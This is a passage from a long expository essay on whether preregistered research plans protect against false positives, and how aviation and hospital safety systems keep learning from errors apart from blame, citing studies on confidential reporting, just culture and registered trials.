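where *e* is the evidence, *h* the hypothesis and *b* the background knowledge that everyone accepts for the time being. The ratio is high when the hypothesis makes the evidence likely and background knowledge alone makes it unlikely. The researcher's intentions do not appear in it, nor do any analyses that the researcher ran and left out.

Rubin illustrates the difference with a researcher who runs several tests, reports only the significant one and then makes up a hypothesis to fit it. This lowers severity in Mayo's sense but leaves Popper's measure unchanged. In a well-known cartoon, which Rubin used in 2020 to discuss undisclosed tests, scientists test whether jelly beans cause acne, try twenty colours and find a link only with green. Suppose a real effect of green beans would produce a significant result 90% of the time, and background knowledge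 alone gives such a result a probability of about 5%. Popper's ratio is then 0.90/0.05, or 18, however many other colours the scientists tried. Under Mayo's approach the other nineteen matter, because each gave the scientists another chance to find a link that was not there.

Popper required tests to be "sincere", but Rubin stresses that this was a requirement on the evidence rather than on the scientist's state of mind. Evidence counts only if it was improbable on background knowledge, with a probability well below one half, and a serious rival theory predicted something different. Other scientists can check both conditions from public information. Popper also thought that a biased scientist did no great damage to science, since colleagues with other biases would be eager to refute that scientist's favourite theory. He once said that criteria of refutation should be "laid down beforehand",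 which seems to favour a plan, but Rubin replies that Popper regarded any such agreement as provisional and open to challenge at any time.

Rubin thinks the nineteen unreported colours matter only if the claim depends on them. If the scientists conclude that at least one colour of jelly bean causes acne, they have tested one joint claim twenty times and should use a stricter threshold. Public data would show all twenty colours. If they conclude only that green ones cause acne, the false positive rate for that claim is still 5%, because a test of red beans has no logical bearing on green ones.

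That is correct for the green claim, but twenty colours give twenty such claims. Even if no jelly bean affects anyone's skin, there is a 64% chance that at least one claim will reach a ratio of 18. Popper relied on later criticism and further tests to eliminate the false ones. This may work well enough when scientists can wait, but a regulator must decide this month whether to put a warning on green jelly beans. Public data will not help her either if the scientists deleted the results for the other colours before publishing.

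### Growing attached to a plan

Rubin also thinks preregistration can do harm. Researchers who have publicly registered a method may become committed to it and, without noticing, dismiss good criticism, pass up a more valid test or neglect to explore their data. Rubin calls this researcher commitment bias and relates it to known tendencies, such as carrying on with a plan after circumstances have changed. Lakens and colleagues answered that education and reporting templates are the best remedy. Rubin doubts these are enough to correct a bias that people do not know they have.

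The mechanism is plausible, but Rubin offers it as a possibility and supports it by analogy. It also fits awkwardly with his finding, averaged across reviews from five fields, that around three-quarters of preregistered studies contain at least one departure. Researchers who depart that often are not holding very firmly to their plans, although they may still keep the parts that matter, such as a poor outcome measure, while changing minor details.

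A successful prediction can also mislead. If someone registers a guess with no theory behind it and happens to be right, readers may credit a theory with the success. Rubin suggests that researchers disclose that they formed a hypothesis after seeing the results, so that nobody mistakes luck for foresight.

### Statistical validity without a plan

Devezer, Navarro and colleagues (2021), in *The case for formal methodology in scientific reform*, argue on mathematical grounds that the plan is not important. They dispute the view, held by many reformers, that researchers may not use the same data both to choose a test and to carry it out. The ordinary t-test takes its sample size, average and measure of spread from the same data, and it is valid because statisticians worked out how the resulting score behaves when all three come from one sample. Devezer and colleagues argue that validity depends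 on correct conditioning, which means calculating the probability of a result in a way that allows for whatever the analyst has already taken from the data.

In one of their examples, an analyst looks at which of two groups has the higher average and then tests for a difference in that direction only. The usual threshold for such a test is a score of 1.645, but using it after looking at the data gives false positives 10% of the time, as it did for the researcher who halved her p-value by switching tests. The analyst can bring the rate back to 5% by raising the threshold to 1.96, even if she filed no plan in advance.

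Devezer and colleagues also ran a simulation with a million repetitions, in which two populations did not differ and the data came from several kinds of distribution. When analysts with no plan chose the direction of the hypothesis from the data and corrected for having done so, their tests kept to the intended false positive rate. Without the correction, the rate could be double. When analysts strictly followed a plan that assumed normally distributed data, and the data were not normal, the rate also exceeded the intended level at some thresholds. Strictly following a plan was therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for a valid test.

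Nosek and colleagues wrote that a registered study with reported departures deserves substantially more confidence than an unregistered one. Devezer and colleagues reply that statistical theory does not support this, a conclusion that also affects supporters of flexible plans. A departure might replace a faulty test with a sound one, or it might add another data-dependent choice that nobody corrects for. They accept that registries have other uses, such as giving reviewers of a whole field a list of studies that is relatively free of publication bias.

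The mathematics is sound, but the correction can be calculated only from a rule that somebody can write down, such as "test in the direction of the higher average". A researcher who looks through the data, tries a few things and settles on what seems sensible has followed no rule that she could state, so neither she nor a reader can calculate the correction. Readers also have to know the rule, which they can learn from a dated plan, a change log, or a full and honest account written afterwards.

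### What a flexible plan can guarantee

Rubin accepts that a precise plan helps readers judge severity in Mayo's sense if the team has to follow it, but denies that it helps at all if the team may depart from it, even for good reasons and with full disclosure. The argument starts from the fact that a false positive rate describes how a procedure would perform over many repetitions with different samples. Over those repetitions, a team that uses Student's test if the two groups are equally spread out and Welch's if they are not will use both tests on the same hypothesis. Rubin treats this as multiple testing, for which *k* tests that each have a false positive rate of *α* have a combined rate of 1 − (1 − *α*)^*k*, or 9.75% for two tests at 5%.

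Other samples would bring other surprises, and each might justify another test. Nobody can list all the possible tests, so *k* is unknown, and so are the false positive rate and the severity. Readers of an unregistered study have the same problem, so Rubin concludes that they learn no more about severity from a flexible plan than from no plan. The objection also applies to a team that followed its plan exactly but would have departed from it if the data had looked different.

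The formula is the weak step because it assumes that the tests are independent and that the team announces an effect if any of them is positive. Rubin's own example meets neither condition. When the two groups are the same size, Student's and Welch's tests produce the same score, and Welch's sets a threshold at least as high, so every positive result from Welch's is also a positive result from Student's. If the populations are normal and equally spread, no way of choosing between the tests can raise the rate above 5%, even though *k* is 2.

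To see what does raise the rate, imagine 1,000 trials of a useless drug. Something unexpected happens in 200 of them, such as the patient who took ten times as long to recover. Assume that every available test has a 5% false positive rate in both ordinary and surprising trials. If the team follows its plan in the 800 ordinary trials, they yield 40 false positives.

| What the team does in the 200 surprising trials | False positives in those 200 | Overall rate |
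|---|---|---|
| Keeps to the planned test | 10 | 5% |
| Switches to one other test, whatever the planned test found | 10 | 5% |
| Switches to one other test only if the planned test found nothing | up to 20 | up to 6% |
| Adds nine independent tests and reports any positive result | about 80 | about 12% |

The second team has two tests available but the same false positive rate as the first, which has one. The rate depends on whether the result influenced the choice of test and on how many attempts the team allowed itself. Rubin is still right that readers cannot tell from the plan which of these teams wrote it, and they also don't know how often surprises occur. If surprises turned up in 750 trials instead of 200, the last team's rate would be about 31%. With no plan and the same habits in every trial, it would be 40%. So a plan limits false positives only to the extent that surprises are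 rare and readers can recognise an invented one.

Readers can protect themselves much better against false positives if the report includes the planned analysis as well as its replacement. Suppose a reader believes in an effect only when both tests find it. Every false positive she accepts is then also a false positive of the planned test, so she accepts at most 50 in 1,000. This limit holds however many other tests the team tried and however often surprises occurred, so she does not need to know *k*. The rule requires a dated plan, because without one the team could call any of its ten tests the main one. Rubin's claim that a flexible plan is no better than none is therefore false for readers who use this rule.

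Readers who accept only the planned test limit false positives, but they will also miss some real effects. The team switched to medians because one extreme patient can hide a real difference between averages. The limit on false positives also depends on which test was planned. When Student's test gives false positives 18% of the time because the groups differ in spread, requiring it limits the rate only to 18%. Sometimes the planned test is impossible, for instance because the wristbands recorded nothing.

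Mayo can answer differently, because her objection to dredging in *Preregistration has a socio-epistemological and a logical rationale* concerns the case at hand rather than the long run. With the statistician David Cox, she has discussed a researcher who planned to relate *y* to *x* and instead relates log *y* to log *x*. The p-value needs correcting if the researcher switched because the logarithms gave a more significant result, but not if the researcher switched because the relationship is closer to a straight line on that scale. On this view, a team that moves to Welch's test because of unequal spread has tested its claim properly, and readers should judge the test it ran and ignore the one it abandoned.

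Rubin anticipates this reply and answers with a dilemma. Repeating the new test on fresh samples would bring new surprises. If the team forbids further departures, the new test will be invalid in some of those samples, just as the old one was. If it permits them, the number of possible tests is unknown again. The team could avoid the dilemma by considering only repetitions that resemble the present sample in the relevant respects, as the statistician Ronald Fisher did. Rubin regards this as legitimate but thinks it abandons the kind of long-run guarantee that Mayo's theory uses. He notes that Mayo, who commented on an earlier draft, does not agree with every point.

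The example with logarithms also shows why the reason for a switch is hard to check. Rubin points out that if the logarithms give both a straighter line and a more significant result, a follower of Mayo has to find out what the researcher was thinking. A plan can settle this in advance with a rule such as "use logarithms if the relationship is curved by more than a stated amount". Anyone can then calculate the error rate of the switch, because it is part of the plan, but this works only for situations the team foresaw.

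When a departure is unforeseen, a team that replaces its planned test after seeing the data cannot present the planned 5% as the new result's false positive rate just because it registered the study and disclosed the change. Supporters of flexible plans are often tempted to claim otherwise, and Rubin's objection holds against that claim. If the team can still run and report the planned test, readers have a result whose error rate did not depend on the change, provided that the test's assumptions hold. If it cannot, readers have to judge the new analysis as Rubin recommends, by considering the data, the reasons for the method and the results of the alternatives.

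## The case for keeping learning apart from blame

Both sides in the dispute over research plans assume that researchers will write down what they did. Pilots and clinicians often have good reason not to. A pilot flying alone who descends too low by mistake, recovers and lands safely may be the only person who knows what went wrong. She could lose her licence if she reports it, and if she doesn't, there is no record to lock or amend.

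Many safety researchers therefore think that one record cannot serve both punishment and learning. Woods (2005), in *Conflicts between Learning and Accountability in Patient Safety*, argues that the threat of punishment makes people defensive and cuts off information about weaknesses in the system. Woods still wants people to answer for their work and cites research in which people who had to explain a decision thought more critically under some conditions and justified themselves under others.

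Woods compares two disasters from February 2003. After the loss of the space shuttle Columbia, an independent board investigated NASA, the US space agency, and published detailed criticism of the whole organisation. NASA acted on it. In the other disaster, a 17-year-old girl died after mistakes in a transplant procedure at Duke University Hospital. The public learned about her death mostly from press reports and the hospital's press releases, while the legal and professional responses took place largely out of public view. The comparison is loose, because a hospital that may face a lawsuit is less free to publish than a government agency. But NASA answered publicly for its failure, and the inquiry looked well beyond which employee to punish.

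### One incident analysed twice

Chris Argyris and Donald Schön, who studied how organisations learn, distinguished single-loop from double-loop learning. Argyris (1982), in *Organizational Learning and Management Information Systems*, explains the difference with a thermostat set to 68 degrees. Turning on the heat when the room gets colder is single-loop learning, because it corrects a deviation and leaves the setting alone. Double-loop learning also includes asking whether 68 is the right setting. *Barriers to learning from incidents and accidents* (2015), by ESReDA, a European association of safety specialists, applies the distinction to accidents. An organisation limited to single-loop learning repairs only the situation that went wrong, whereas double-loop learning also addresses the policies and assumptions behind it.

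Tamuz (2004), in *Understanding Accident Precursors*, gives an example that can be analysed both ways. Skilled pilots flying smaller aircraft behind Boeing 757s almost lost control in the wake turbulence. In a single-loop analysis, investigators would check whether the pilots had kept the prescribed distance. If they had been too close, their airline could retrain them. But they had kept the distance, so the investigators would find no error to correct. In a double-loop analysis, investigators would ask whether the prescribed distance was long enough behind a 757.

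Analysts at a confidential reporting system run by NASA spotted a problem with wake turbulence in pilots' reports. Their data did not reach the right officials at the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates US aviation, and nobody corrected the problem until it had caused several accidents.

A disciplinary inquiry would probably have missed the problem even if every pilot had been completely honest. It has to judge conduct by the rule in force at the time, since punishing a pilot for breaking a rule that the regulator adopted later would be unfair. It therefore takes as given the rule that a double-loop analysis has to question.

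Fear makes this worse. Argyris observes that errors become much harder to identify when correcting them would get a person or department into trouble. Staff withhold information from their managers or doctor it. Managers then monitor them more closely, which makes staff more fearful and more careful about what they reveal. At a large newspaper that Argyris advised, the top managers hoped that a clearer structure and a tighter financial information system would reduce their rivalry. After a year some errors had disappeared, but the harder ones were now hidden inside the new system. Argyris is describing a client who had rejected his diagnosis, so his account illustrates the mechanism but does not prove it.

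### Learning from events that hardly ever happen

An organisation that has one serious accident in twenty years cannot learn by trial and error. *Learning from samples of one or fewer* (March, Sproull and Tamuz, 1991) describes two strategies for such cases. The organisation can collect more detail about the rare event and more interpretations of it, or it can simulate experience, for instance by working out how a near miss might have ended.

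A single event often supports opposite lessons. If two aircraft pass within 100 metres of each other and one pilot swerves in time, an airline can conclude that its pilots are good at avoiding collisions or that its procedures nearly led to a fatal one. More near misses might show which conclusion is right, but the airline is trying to prevent them. It therefore has to keep both interpretations open and revisit them when something similar happens.

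March and colleagues assess the two strategies for reliability and validity. Roughly, an interpretation is reliable if people in the organisation share it and it stays stable, and valid if it helps them understand and predict events. A reliable interpretation may not be valid, because everyone may agree on an official explanation that is wrong. Punishment needs a stable verdict, because an airline has to decide whether to suspend a pilot even if another interpretation is possible. For learning, the organisation has to keep the facts on file in enough detail for somebody to interpret them differently later.

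According to Tamuz, after an accident NASA's analysts routinely search their database for earlier near accidents that happened under similar conditions. A report that looked like an isolated oddity when a pilot filed it may turn out to have been a warning.

### How aviation separates the two purposes

Annex 13 gives accident investigations the "sole objective" of preventing accidents and incidents, and keeps them apart from proceedings over blame. ICAO suggests using different experts for each. The two groups may still need to coordinate at the accident site and while gathering facts, so they share much of the evidence but analyse it separately.

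The protections came in stages. An amendment adopted in 1975 covered the objective of investigations and gave some investigation records privileged status. The rule separating investigations from blame proceedings followed in 1994. In 2010 ICAO strengthened that rule and added a provision against disclosing the names of the people involved.

US law also bars lawyers in a lawsuit for damages from using a report that contains the NTSB's conclusion about probable cause, although they can use the investigators' factual report. Because the Board separates facts from findings, an airline that disputes the cause does not have to argue against the Board's opinion in front of a jury, and injured passengers can still use the facts.

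Keeping blame out of the report does not help much if the government running the investigation may itself be at fault. ICAO (2026) adopted new standards on conflicts of interest in March, after accidents linked to suspected "unlawful interference", its term for acts such as hijacking and sabotage. From November 2028, a state's options will include handing an investigation to another state or inviting outside observers.

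Annex 13 covers accidents and serious incidents, which investigators usually hear about anyway. The regulator depends much more on people to report smaller errors. The FAA started a voluntary reporting programme in 1975 and within months arranged for NASA to receive the reports, because people would report more freely to a body that could not punish them.

FAA's *Aviation Safety Reporting Program* (2021) sets out how NASA and the FAA treat safety reports. NASA stamps the time on the strip that identifies the reporter, returns it as a receipt and keeps no copy. It also deletes anything else in the report that could identify the people involved. The FAA promises not to ask for the report or use it in enforcement. These protections don't cover reports about accidents or criminal offences, which NASA passes to the authorities with the names left in.

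The FAA may still learn of a violation from another source, such as an air traffic controller. It can then record a finding that the pilot broke a rule, but it will not fine her or suspend her certificate if she meets four conditions:

- The violation was inadvertent and not deliberate.
- It did not involve a crime, an accident or a lack of qualification or competence.
- The FAA has not found her in violation of its rules during the previous five years.
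- She can prove that she sent NASA a report within 10 days of the violation, or of the date when she knew or should have known about it.

The returned strip supplies that proof. It is a dated accountability record that the pilot can produce in her own defence. The rest of the report, now anonymous, becomes a separate record for everyone else to learn from.

Protection from penalties affects what pilots report. Tamuz found that some reports were terse summaries that pilots had apparently filed only to protect themselves. Others explained in detail how a violation had nearly led to an accident, and some described dangers even though the pilot had broken no rule and gained nothing by reporting. Because the number of reports depends on the incentives to file them, it is a poor measure of how often errors happen.

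### When a regulator can share the record

Tamuz compares NASA's system with two others that handled confessions differently. The FAA ran its own system for reporting near midair collisions. American Airlines, its pilots' union and the FAA's regional office set up a scheme called ASAP, in which a committee from all three dealt with reports.

| System | What a pilot risked by reporting an unintentional violation | What others could learn |
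|---|---|---|
| FAA near midair collision system | Enforcement action based on her own report | Less, because pilots had a reason not to report violations |
| NASA's confidential system | No use of the report against her, and usually no penalty if the FAA found out elsewhere | National patterns, but not which airline had the problem |
| ASAP | An administrative reprimand instead of a punitive sanction | Problems at the airline itself, which the committee could act on |

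ASAP counts against the view that one record cannot serve both learning and blame. The regulator sat on the committee, knew about the violation and issued a reprimand. Reports still came in, and the airline used them to retrain pilots and rewrite confusing procedures. The regulator also received reports through the FAA's near-midair system, but there it had not promised a mild response. That promise probably mattered more than keeping reports from the regulator. Tamuz describes how the schemes worked but does not give reporting rates from a controlled comparison, so differences in trust between airlines and their pilots could also have mattered.

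Separating learning from blame also has a drawback. NASA can advise the FAA but cannot change a rule, and the information about the 757 got lost between the two organisations. Carroll and Fahlbruch (2011) insist in *The gift of failure* that learning requires action as well as understanding. By that standard, an organisation has learned nothing from an excellent confidential report if everyone carries on as before.

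Blame can also distort how organisations categorise information. When two aircraft came too close, US air traffic centres recorded either an "operational error" by the controller or a "pilot deviation", depending on who was accountable. The two types of incident were stored in separate databases, which made it harder to find common causes. Controllers did not report a near miss over New York's La Guardia Airport because it did not meet the technical definition of an operational error. The system lost a potentially valuable warning because no controller was to blame.

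Accountability sometimes helps people learn. Tamuz mentions a blood bank that investigated some events even though they could not have harmed a patient, because they might have prompted a regulatory inspection. At a hospital pharmacy, by contrast, the definition of a reportable error reduced the information reaching the rest of the hospital, although the pharmacists still learned from errors among themselves. The threat of inspection fell on the blood bank as an organisation, which could reduce it by investigating, whereas someone who expects to be personally threatened can reduce the threat by saying less.

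### What pilots tell themselves after a close call

Fear of blame may affect what people think as well as what they report. The psychologists Michael Morris and Paul Moore tested this in *Lessons We Don't Learn* (2000), using pilots' "what if" thoughts after near accidents. They studied thoughts that were upward-directed (the pilot imagines a better outcome) and self-focused (the pilot's own behaviour would have produced it).

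After taxiing onto a runway and narrowly missing a landing aircraft, a pilot might think, "If I had looked left, we would never have been that close." This thought is upward-directed, meaning that it imagines a better outcome, and self-focused, meaning that it concerns her own behaviour. She can learn from it what to do differently next time, which she can't do from two other thoughts she might have. "If the controller had warned me" also imagines a better outcome but depends on someone else. "If I had been a second earlier, we would all be dead" concerns her own behaviour but imagines a worse outcome.

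Morris and Moore predicted that pilots would learn more when they had such self-critical thoughts, and that being accountable to superiors in an organisation would suppress them. They first analysed narrative reports in NASA's database that experienced pilots had filed after real dangerous incidents, looking at the "what if" thoughts in each report and the lessons the pilot drew. As predicted, self-critical thoughts were associated with learning, and pilots who answered to organisational superiors were less likely to have them.

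The patterns in the written reports could have other explanations. A pilot who writes at length will tend to include more thoughts and more lessons, whether or not one leads to the other. Pilots who answer to an employer may also differ from other pilots in their training and aircraft. Morris and Moore therefore ran laboratory experiments in which college students faced dangerous incidents in a flight simulator. They randomly assigned the students to different accountability conditions, so pre-existing differences between the groups were unlikely to explain what they found. The effects were in the same direction as in the reports.

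Random assignment makes it more believable that accountability itself reduces learning, but the students in the simulator had no careers at stake. In the real reports, pilots with superiors showed less self-criticism even though NASA's system promised them confidentiality. That promise may persuade pilots to file reports without making them more candid with themselves.

More self-criticism does not always help the organisation. *Counterfactual Thinking About Accidents and the Human Error Fallacy* (Moore, Morris and Sim, 1998) reports three studies in which people imagining how an accident could have been avoided tended to change what somebody did, and then chose remedies that focused too narrowly on human behaviour. The pilot on the runway is right to think about looking left, because that is what she controls. Her airline could also ask for better signs or a different taxi route, and it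 will miss those options if it simply adopts her lesson. Her self-criticism is mostly single-loop learning, so somebody else has to consider changes to the signs and routes.

### Rules that everyone knows

As safety researchers turned their attention to systems, some people worried that individuals were escaping responsibility. Woods quotes the chair of a nursing board, who objected that "you can't blame an inanimate thing". In 2009 the physicians Robert Wachter and Peter Pronovost, two leading figures in patient safety, accepted that "no blame" is the right response to most errors. They objected only to applying it when staff repeatedly ignore a reasonable safety rule.

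Their main example was hand washing. In The Health Care Blog's *Physician Accountability for Violation of Safety Rules* (2009), Wachter wrote that most hospitals had compliance rates between 30% and 70%, despite gel dispensers every couple of feet and posters of senior doctors cleaning their hands. His own hospital would suspend him for failing to sign his discharge dictations, but he could go five years without washing his hands and face no penalty.

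*Balancing "no blame" with accountability in patient safety* (Wachter and Pronovost, 2009) proposed penalising repeated failures, mostly by suspending clinical privileges. According to Neerukonda's summary in *Medical Error and Individual Accountability* (2011), the hospital would first educate and counsel offenders, and those who persisted might then lose privileges for a week or two. The same consequences would apply to doctors, nurses and technicians. Wachter and Pronovost would also require hospitals to try to fix any underlying system problems before punishing anyone, according to Infection Control Today's *Preventing Medical Errors*.

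They pointed to aviation as a model. Chesley Sullenberger, the airline captain who landed a jet on the Hudson River in 2009, told Wachter that if a pilot refused to complete a pre-flight checklist, the co-pilot would not agree to take off and the airline would fire the pilot. Such a firing is compatible with confidential reporting, because the FAA's waiver excludes deliberate violations.

Punishing doctors who don't clean their hands interferes little with learning, because a colleague or a camera can see whether they use the gel and the hospital doesn't depend on their confessions. But a nurse who picks up the wrong vial and notices just in time may be the only witness, so the hospital may never learn of the mistake if the nurse fears punishment. Penalties are easiest to defend when other people can observe the violation, experts agree on the rule, and following it takes little judgment.

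Wachter and Pronovost had better evidence that existing methods were failing than that penalties would work. In the same post, Wachter wrote that neither of them had found a hospital with meaningful penalties for habitual offenders, so they had no results to compare. A doctor commenting on The Health Care Blog described a hospital where the chief executive personally confronted staff who skipped hand washing and compliance rose from 7% to between 85% and 90%. Even if the figures are right, some staff may have washed their hands only while the chief executive was watching.

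Punishing something so common is also difficult in practice. If half the staff break a rule, a hospital cannot suspend them all, so managers will have to choose whom to pursue. So many violations could also mean that the rule is hard to follow on a busy ward, but staff will be reluctant to say so once that counts as admitting they broke it.

### Who draws the line

Supporters of a "just culture" want the response to match the type of conduct. In the safety consultant David Marx's version, managers console someone who made an honest slip, coach someone who drifted into a risky habit, and punish someone who knowingly took a serious and unjustified risk. The psychologist James Reason suggested also asking whether a similarly qualified colleague might have done the same in that situation. If so, punishing the individual will probably not make anyone safer.

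Somebody still has to apply these categories. The FAA decides whether a pilot's violation was inadvertent, a condition that *NASA's potentially complicating caveat*, a column from the Aircraft Owners and Pilots Association, singles out for discussion. A pilot might deliberately fly on towards bad weather and then enter cloud by accident. The violation looks inadvertent if the FAA starts from the entry into cloud, but much less so if it starts from the decision to continue. In a hospital, a manager often chooses the starting point, and that manager may have written the rota that left the ward short of staff.

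Even an impartial panel would punish many people for honest errors, because most errors are honest. Consider a group of 1,000 staff who have each broken a safety rule, 950 by an honest slip and 50 through recklessness. If a panel classified 90% of each group correctly and punished everyone it judged reckless, it would punish 45 reckless people and 95 who had made honest slips, so about two-thirds of those punished would not have been reckless.

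Waiting for a second violation before punishing anyone, as Wachter and Pronovost propose, greatly reduces wrongful punishment. If everyone breaks a rule again and the panel punishes only people it judges reckless both times, it will punish about 40 reckless people and 10 innocent ones. That calculation assumes the panel's mistakes are independent, but a manager who misjudges a nurse because he dislikes her will probably misjudge her again.

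An organisation can change which conduct it will punish in future, but it should not apply the change to what people have already admitted, because they relied on its promise of protection when they decided to speak. A hospital can announce that from June it will penalise repeated failures to wash hands. If it uses the new rule against a nurse who admitted such failures in March, it breaks its promise to her and gives other staff a reason to keep quiet.

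A finding that someone was reckless may be wrong. After a Royal Air Force Chinook crashed in 1994, two senior officers found the dead pilots negligent, and that finding was disputed for years. Clearing a person when new evidence appears does not betray anyone who reported in confidence. Changing an "honest slip" to "reckless" is riskier, because the new evidence may come from the person's own protected account. The FAA addresses this by acting only on information from other sources.

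Time can also make a judgment worse. Woods notes that knowing the outcome biases people's view of the decisions that led to it, and that after a failure even ordinary variations in work can look like ominous warnings. Suppose a patient dies a week after a panel has classified a nurse's mistake as a slip. The death is some evidence of how much harm the mistake did, but not of what the nurse knew when she made it. By itself, it is a reason to investigate further but not to reclassify her conduct.

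There should be a way to correct findings even when no penalty follows. Under the FAA's terms, a pilot can keep her certificate and still have a violation on record. If she makes another innocent mistake within five years, the earlier finding can make her ineligible to have the penalty waived, even if that finding was wrong.

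## Does a plan written in advance change what is reported?

Confidential reporting encourages pilots to be candid by protecting them, whereas preregistration exposes researchers to scrutiny, since anyone can check their paper against the plan. If the scrutiny works, preregistered studies should report positive results (ones that support the hypothesis) less often than other studies, because researchers cannot so easily drop a failed test or search for one that succeeds.

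### Positive results with and without a plan

Bennett, Blake and colleagues (2026), in *The Uptake of Preregistration*, examined 2,006 articles that 19 sports science journals published in 2024. Only 201 reported a preregistration. Among articles that stated a hypothesis, the results fully supported it in 61 of the 134 preregistered studies (45.5%) and 608 of the 1,072 others (56.7%). The results did not support it at all in 28% of the preregistered studies and 15% of the others.

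Bennett and colleagues consider the difference in full support too small to matter in practice, and the plans may not have caused it. Eight of the journals required registration for clinical trials, but none required it for every study, so the preregistered group probably contains more trials of treatments. A prediction that a new training programme will work may fail more often than a prediction that sprinters have stronger legs than joggers.

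The gap was slightly wider in research that links brain measurements to psychological traits. *Brain Association Studies in 2024* covers 515 studies, of which only 26 mentioned a preregistration. Of those 26, 21 (81%) reported at least one significant association, compared with 475 of the other 489 (97%). Only five preregistered studies reported none. Three of the 26 were replications, and none of the other 489 were. If all three replications were among those five, the rate for the remaining preregistered studies would be 21 of 23 (91%). The measure is also crude, because a team that tests dozens of associations will usually find a significant one with or without a plan.

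In psychology, by contrast, van den Akker, van Assen and colleagues, in *Effectiveness of Preregistration in Psychology*, matched 193 preregistered studies with 193 similar ones without preregistration and found no association between preregistration and either statistical significance or effect size. Pick, Takola and colleagues, in *Pre-registration and Registered Reports in Ecology and Evolutionary Biology*, put the difference in the rate of null results at one percentage point, but the estimate is imprecise. If it is in log odds, as is usual for yes-or-no outcomes, its margin of error includes a fall of ten points, about what Bennett and colleagues found.

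The preregistered psychology studies also had much larger samples, averaging 960 against 537, and this could hide an effect of the plans. Larger samples detect more real effects, which raises the number of positive results even if the plans lower it. Suppose, with invented numbers, that each group tests 200 hypotheses, half of them true. Teams without plans detect 60 of the 100 real effects and, by trying several analyses, also report 20 false ones. Teams with plans and larger samples detect 75 real effects and report only 5 false ones. Both groups publish 80 positive results, but the false share falls from one in four to one in sixteen.

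Van den Akker and colleagues' data cannot show whether this happened. *Preregistration in practice*, a fuller account of the same comparison, reports that the preregistered studies more often included a power analysis, a calculation of how large a sample the study needs. Writing a plan may prompt researchers to make that calculation, or careful researchers may do both.

### When a journal accepts a paper before the results exist

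A Registered Report is an article that reviewers assess twice. They read the introduction and methods before the team collects its data, and can ask for changes. If the journal accepts the plan, it promises to publish the paper whatever the results, as long as the team follows the plan. Reviewers then compare the finished paper with the plan.

The difference in positive results is much larger for Registered Reports than for ordinary preregistration. In *An Excess of Positive Results*, Scheel, Schijen and Lakens (2021) looked at the first hypothesis in each of 71 psychology Registered Reports and in a random sample of 152 ordinary papers. They found positive results in 44% of the Registered Reports and 96% of the ordinary papers.

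Researchers may choose the format for riskier hypotheses, or to retest a finding they already doubt, which would lower the 44% but cannot explain the 96%. Psychologists commonly aim for a sample large enough to detect a real effect 80% of the time, so only 80% of studies would get positive results even if every hypothesis they tested were true. Something must have removed negative results from the ordinary literature or turned them into positive ones. The 44% is about what one would expect if roughly half the hypotheses were true.

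The comparison cannot show who had been removing the negative results. Journals may have rejected them, authors may not have submitted them, or authors may have reanalysed the data until the results became positive. Registered Reports make all three harder. Scheel and colleagues suggest that less publication bias, fewer false positives or both plausibly explain part of the difference. Only the false positives and the results that authors chose to withhold have much to do with holding authors to a plan. The promise to publish would bring more negative results into print even if no author had ever misreported anything.

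Pick and colleagues note that some earlier evidence for preregistration combined preregistered studies with Registered Reports. In one such comparison, 48% of results were significant in the combined group, against 66% in standard articles. Registered Reports may account for much of that difference. Other researchers also rated Registered Reports as more rigorous than ordinary papers, which could reflect the early review as much as the commitment to a plan.

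### Heart trials before and after registration

The best-known evidence for registration in medicine comes from trials funded by the US National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute (NHLBI). In *Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased*, Kaplan and Irvin (2015) collected 55 of the institute's large trials of drugs and dietary supplements for heart disease. Of the 30 published before 2000, 17 (57%) found a significant benefit on their primary outcome, the measure meant to decide whether a treatment works. Of the 25 published from 2000 onwards, 2 (8%) did.

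All of the later trials, but none of the earlier ones, had registered before publication. Registration requires investigators to name their primary outcome in advance, so they can't wait to see which of blood pressure, heart attacks or artery width improved and then call that one primary. Kaplan and Irvin found that 12 of the 25 later trials reported a significant benefit on some other cardiovascular measure. If investigators had been free to choose their primary outcome after seeing the results, roughly half of these trials might have claimed success, not far from the 57% before 2000.

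That is suggestive, but the registered trials are exactly the later ones, so anything else that changed around 2000 could also explain the fall. Kaplan and Irvin ruled out a few candidates. For example, stronger comparison treatments don't explain it, since 64% of the later trials used a placebo, against 60% of the earlier ones. They could less easily rule out improvements in routine heart care, which leave a new treatment less room to help. The institute was also directly involved in running nearly 80% of the later trials, whereas outside investigators had initiated most of the earlier ones.

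Twelve of the 25 later trials received their first funding before 1997, when US law created the registry, so their teams must have registered some time after designing them. Late registration can still commit a team to a primary outcome before anyone sees the results, but Kaplan and Irvin required only that trials be registered before publication.

Deaths provide a partial check because investigators cannot easily redefine death. Five of the earlier trials found a significant reduction in deaths from all causes, and at most one of the later trials did. If selective choice of outcomes were the only explanation, the results for deaths should not have followed the same pattern. The numbers are small enough that this could be chance, but they fit the idea that treatments had become harder to improve on.

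### Economics trials with and without an analysis plan

Economists often register a trial without saying how they will analyse it. The AEA RCT Registry requires only a few basic details, and about half of researchers choose to attach an analysis plan. Brodeur, Cook and colleagues (2024), in *Do Pre-registration and Pre-analysis Plans Reduce p-Hacking and Publication Bias?*, used this difference to study registration and analysis plans separately. They collected 15,992 test results from 314 randomised trials published in 15 leading economics journals between 2018 and 2021. Of these trials, 83 were preregistered, and 44 of those had a plan.

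Brodeur and colleagues looked for an excess of results just past the threshold for significance. If nobody is pushing results over the threshold, about as many should fall just below it as just above it. An excess just above suggests that researchers searched for a significant result or that journals preferred one, though the method cannot distinguish between these explanations.

Registration alone made no clear difference to the pile-up of results just on the significant side of the threshold. Preregistered results near the threshold were two percentage points less likely than others to be significant, a gap that could easily be chance. In a separate estimate, significant results were 1.65 times as likely to be published as insignificant ones among preregistered trials, and 1.67 times as likely among the rest.

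Among the registered trials, an analysis plan did seem to matter. Results near the 5% threshold were about ten percentage points less likely to be significant in trials that had one. In trials with a plan, significant results were 1.38 times as likely to be published as insignificant ones, compared with 2.09 times in trials without a plan. At the looser 10% threshold, however, plans made no difference to the pile-up of just-significant results.

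Trials with an analysis plan did not, however, have a significantly smaller pile-up than unregistered trials. Part of the contrast between registered trials with and without plans may therefore come from an unusually large pile-up in those without. Brodeur and colleagues wonder whether some researchers register the bare minimum to gain credibility without accepting any restriction. If so, the researchers who skip the plan are the ones most likely to massage their results, and requiring a plan might not stop them.

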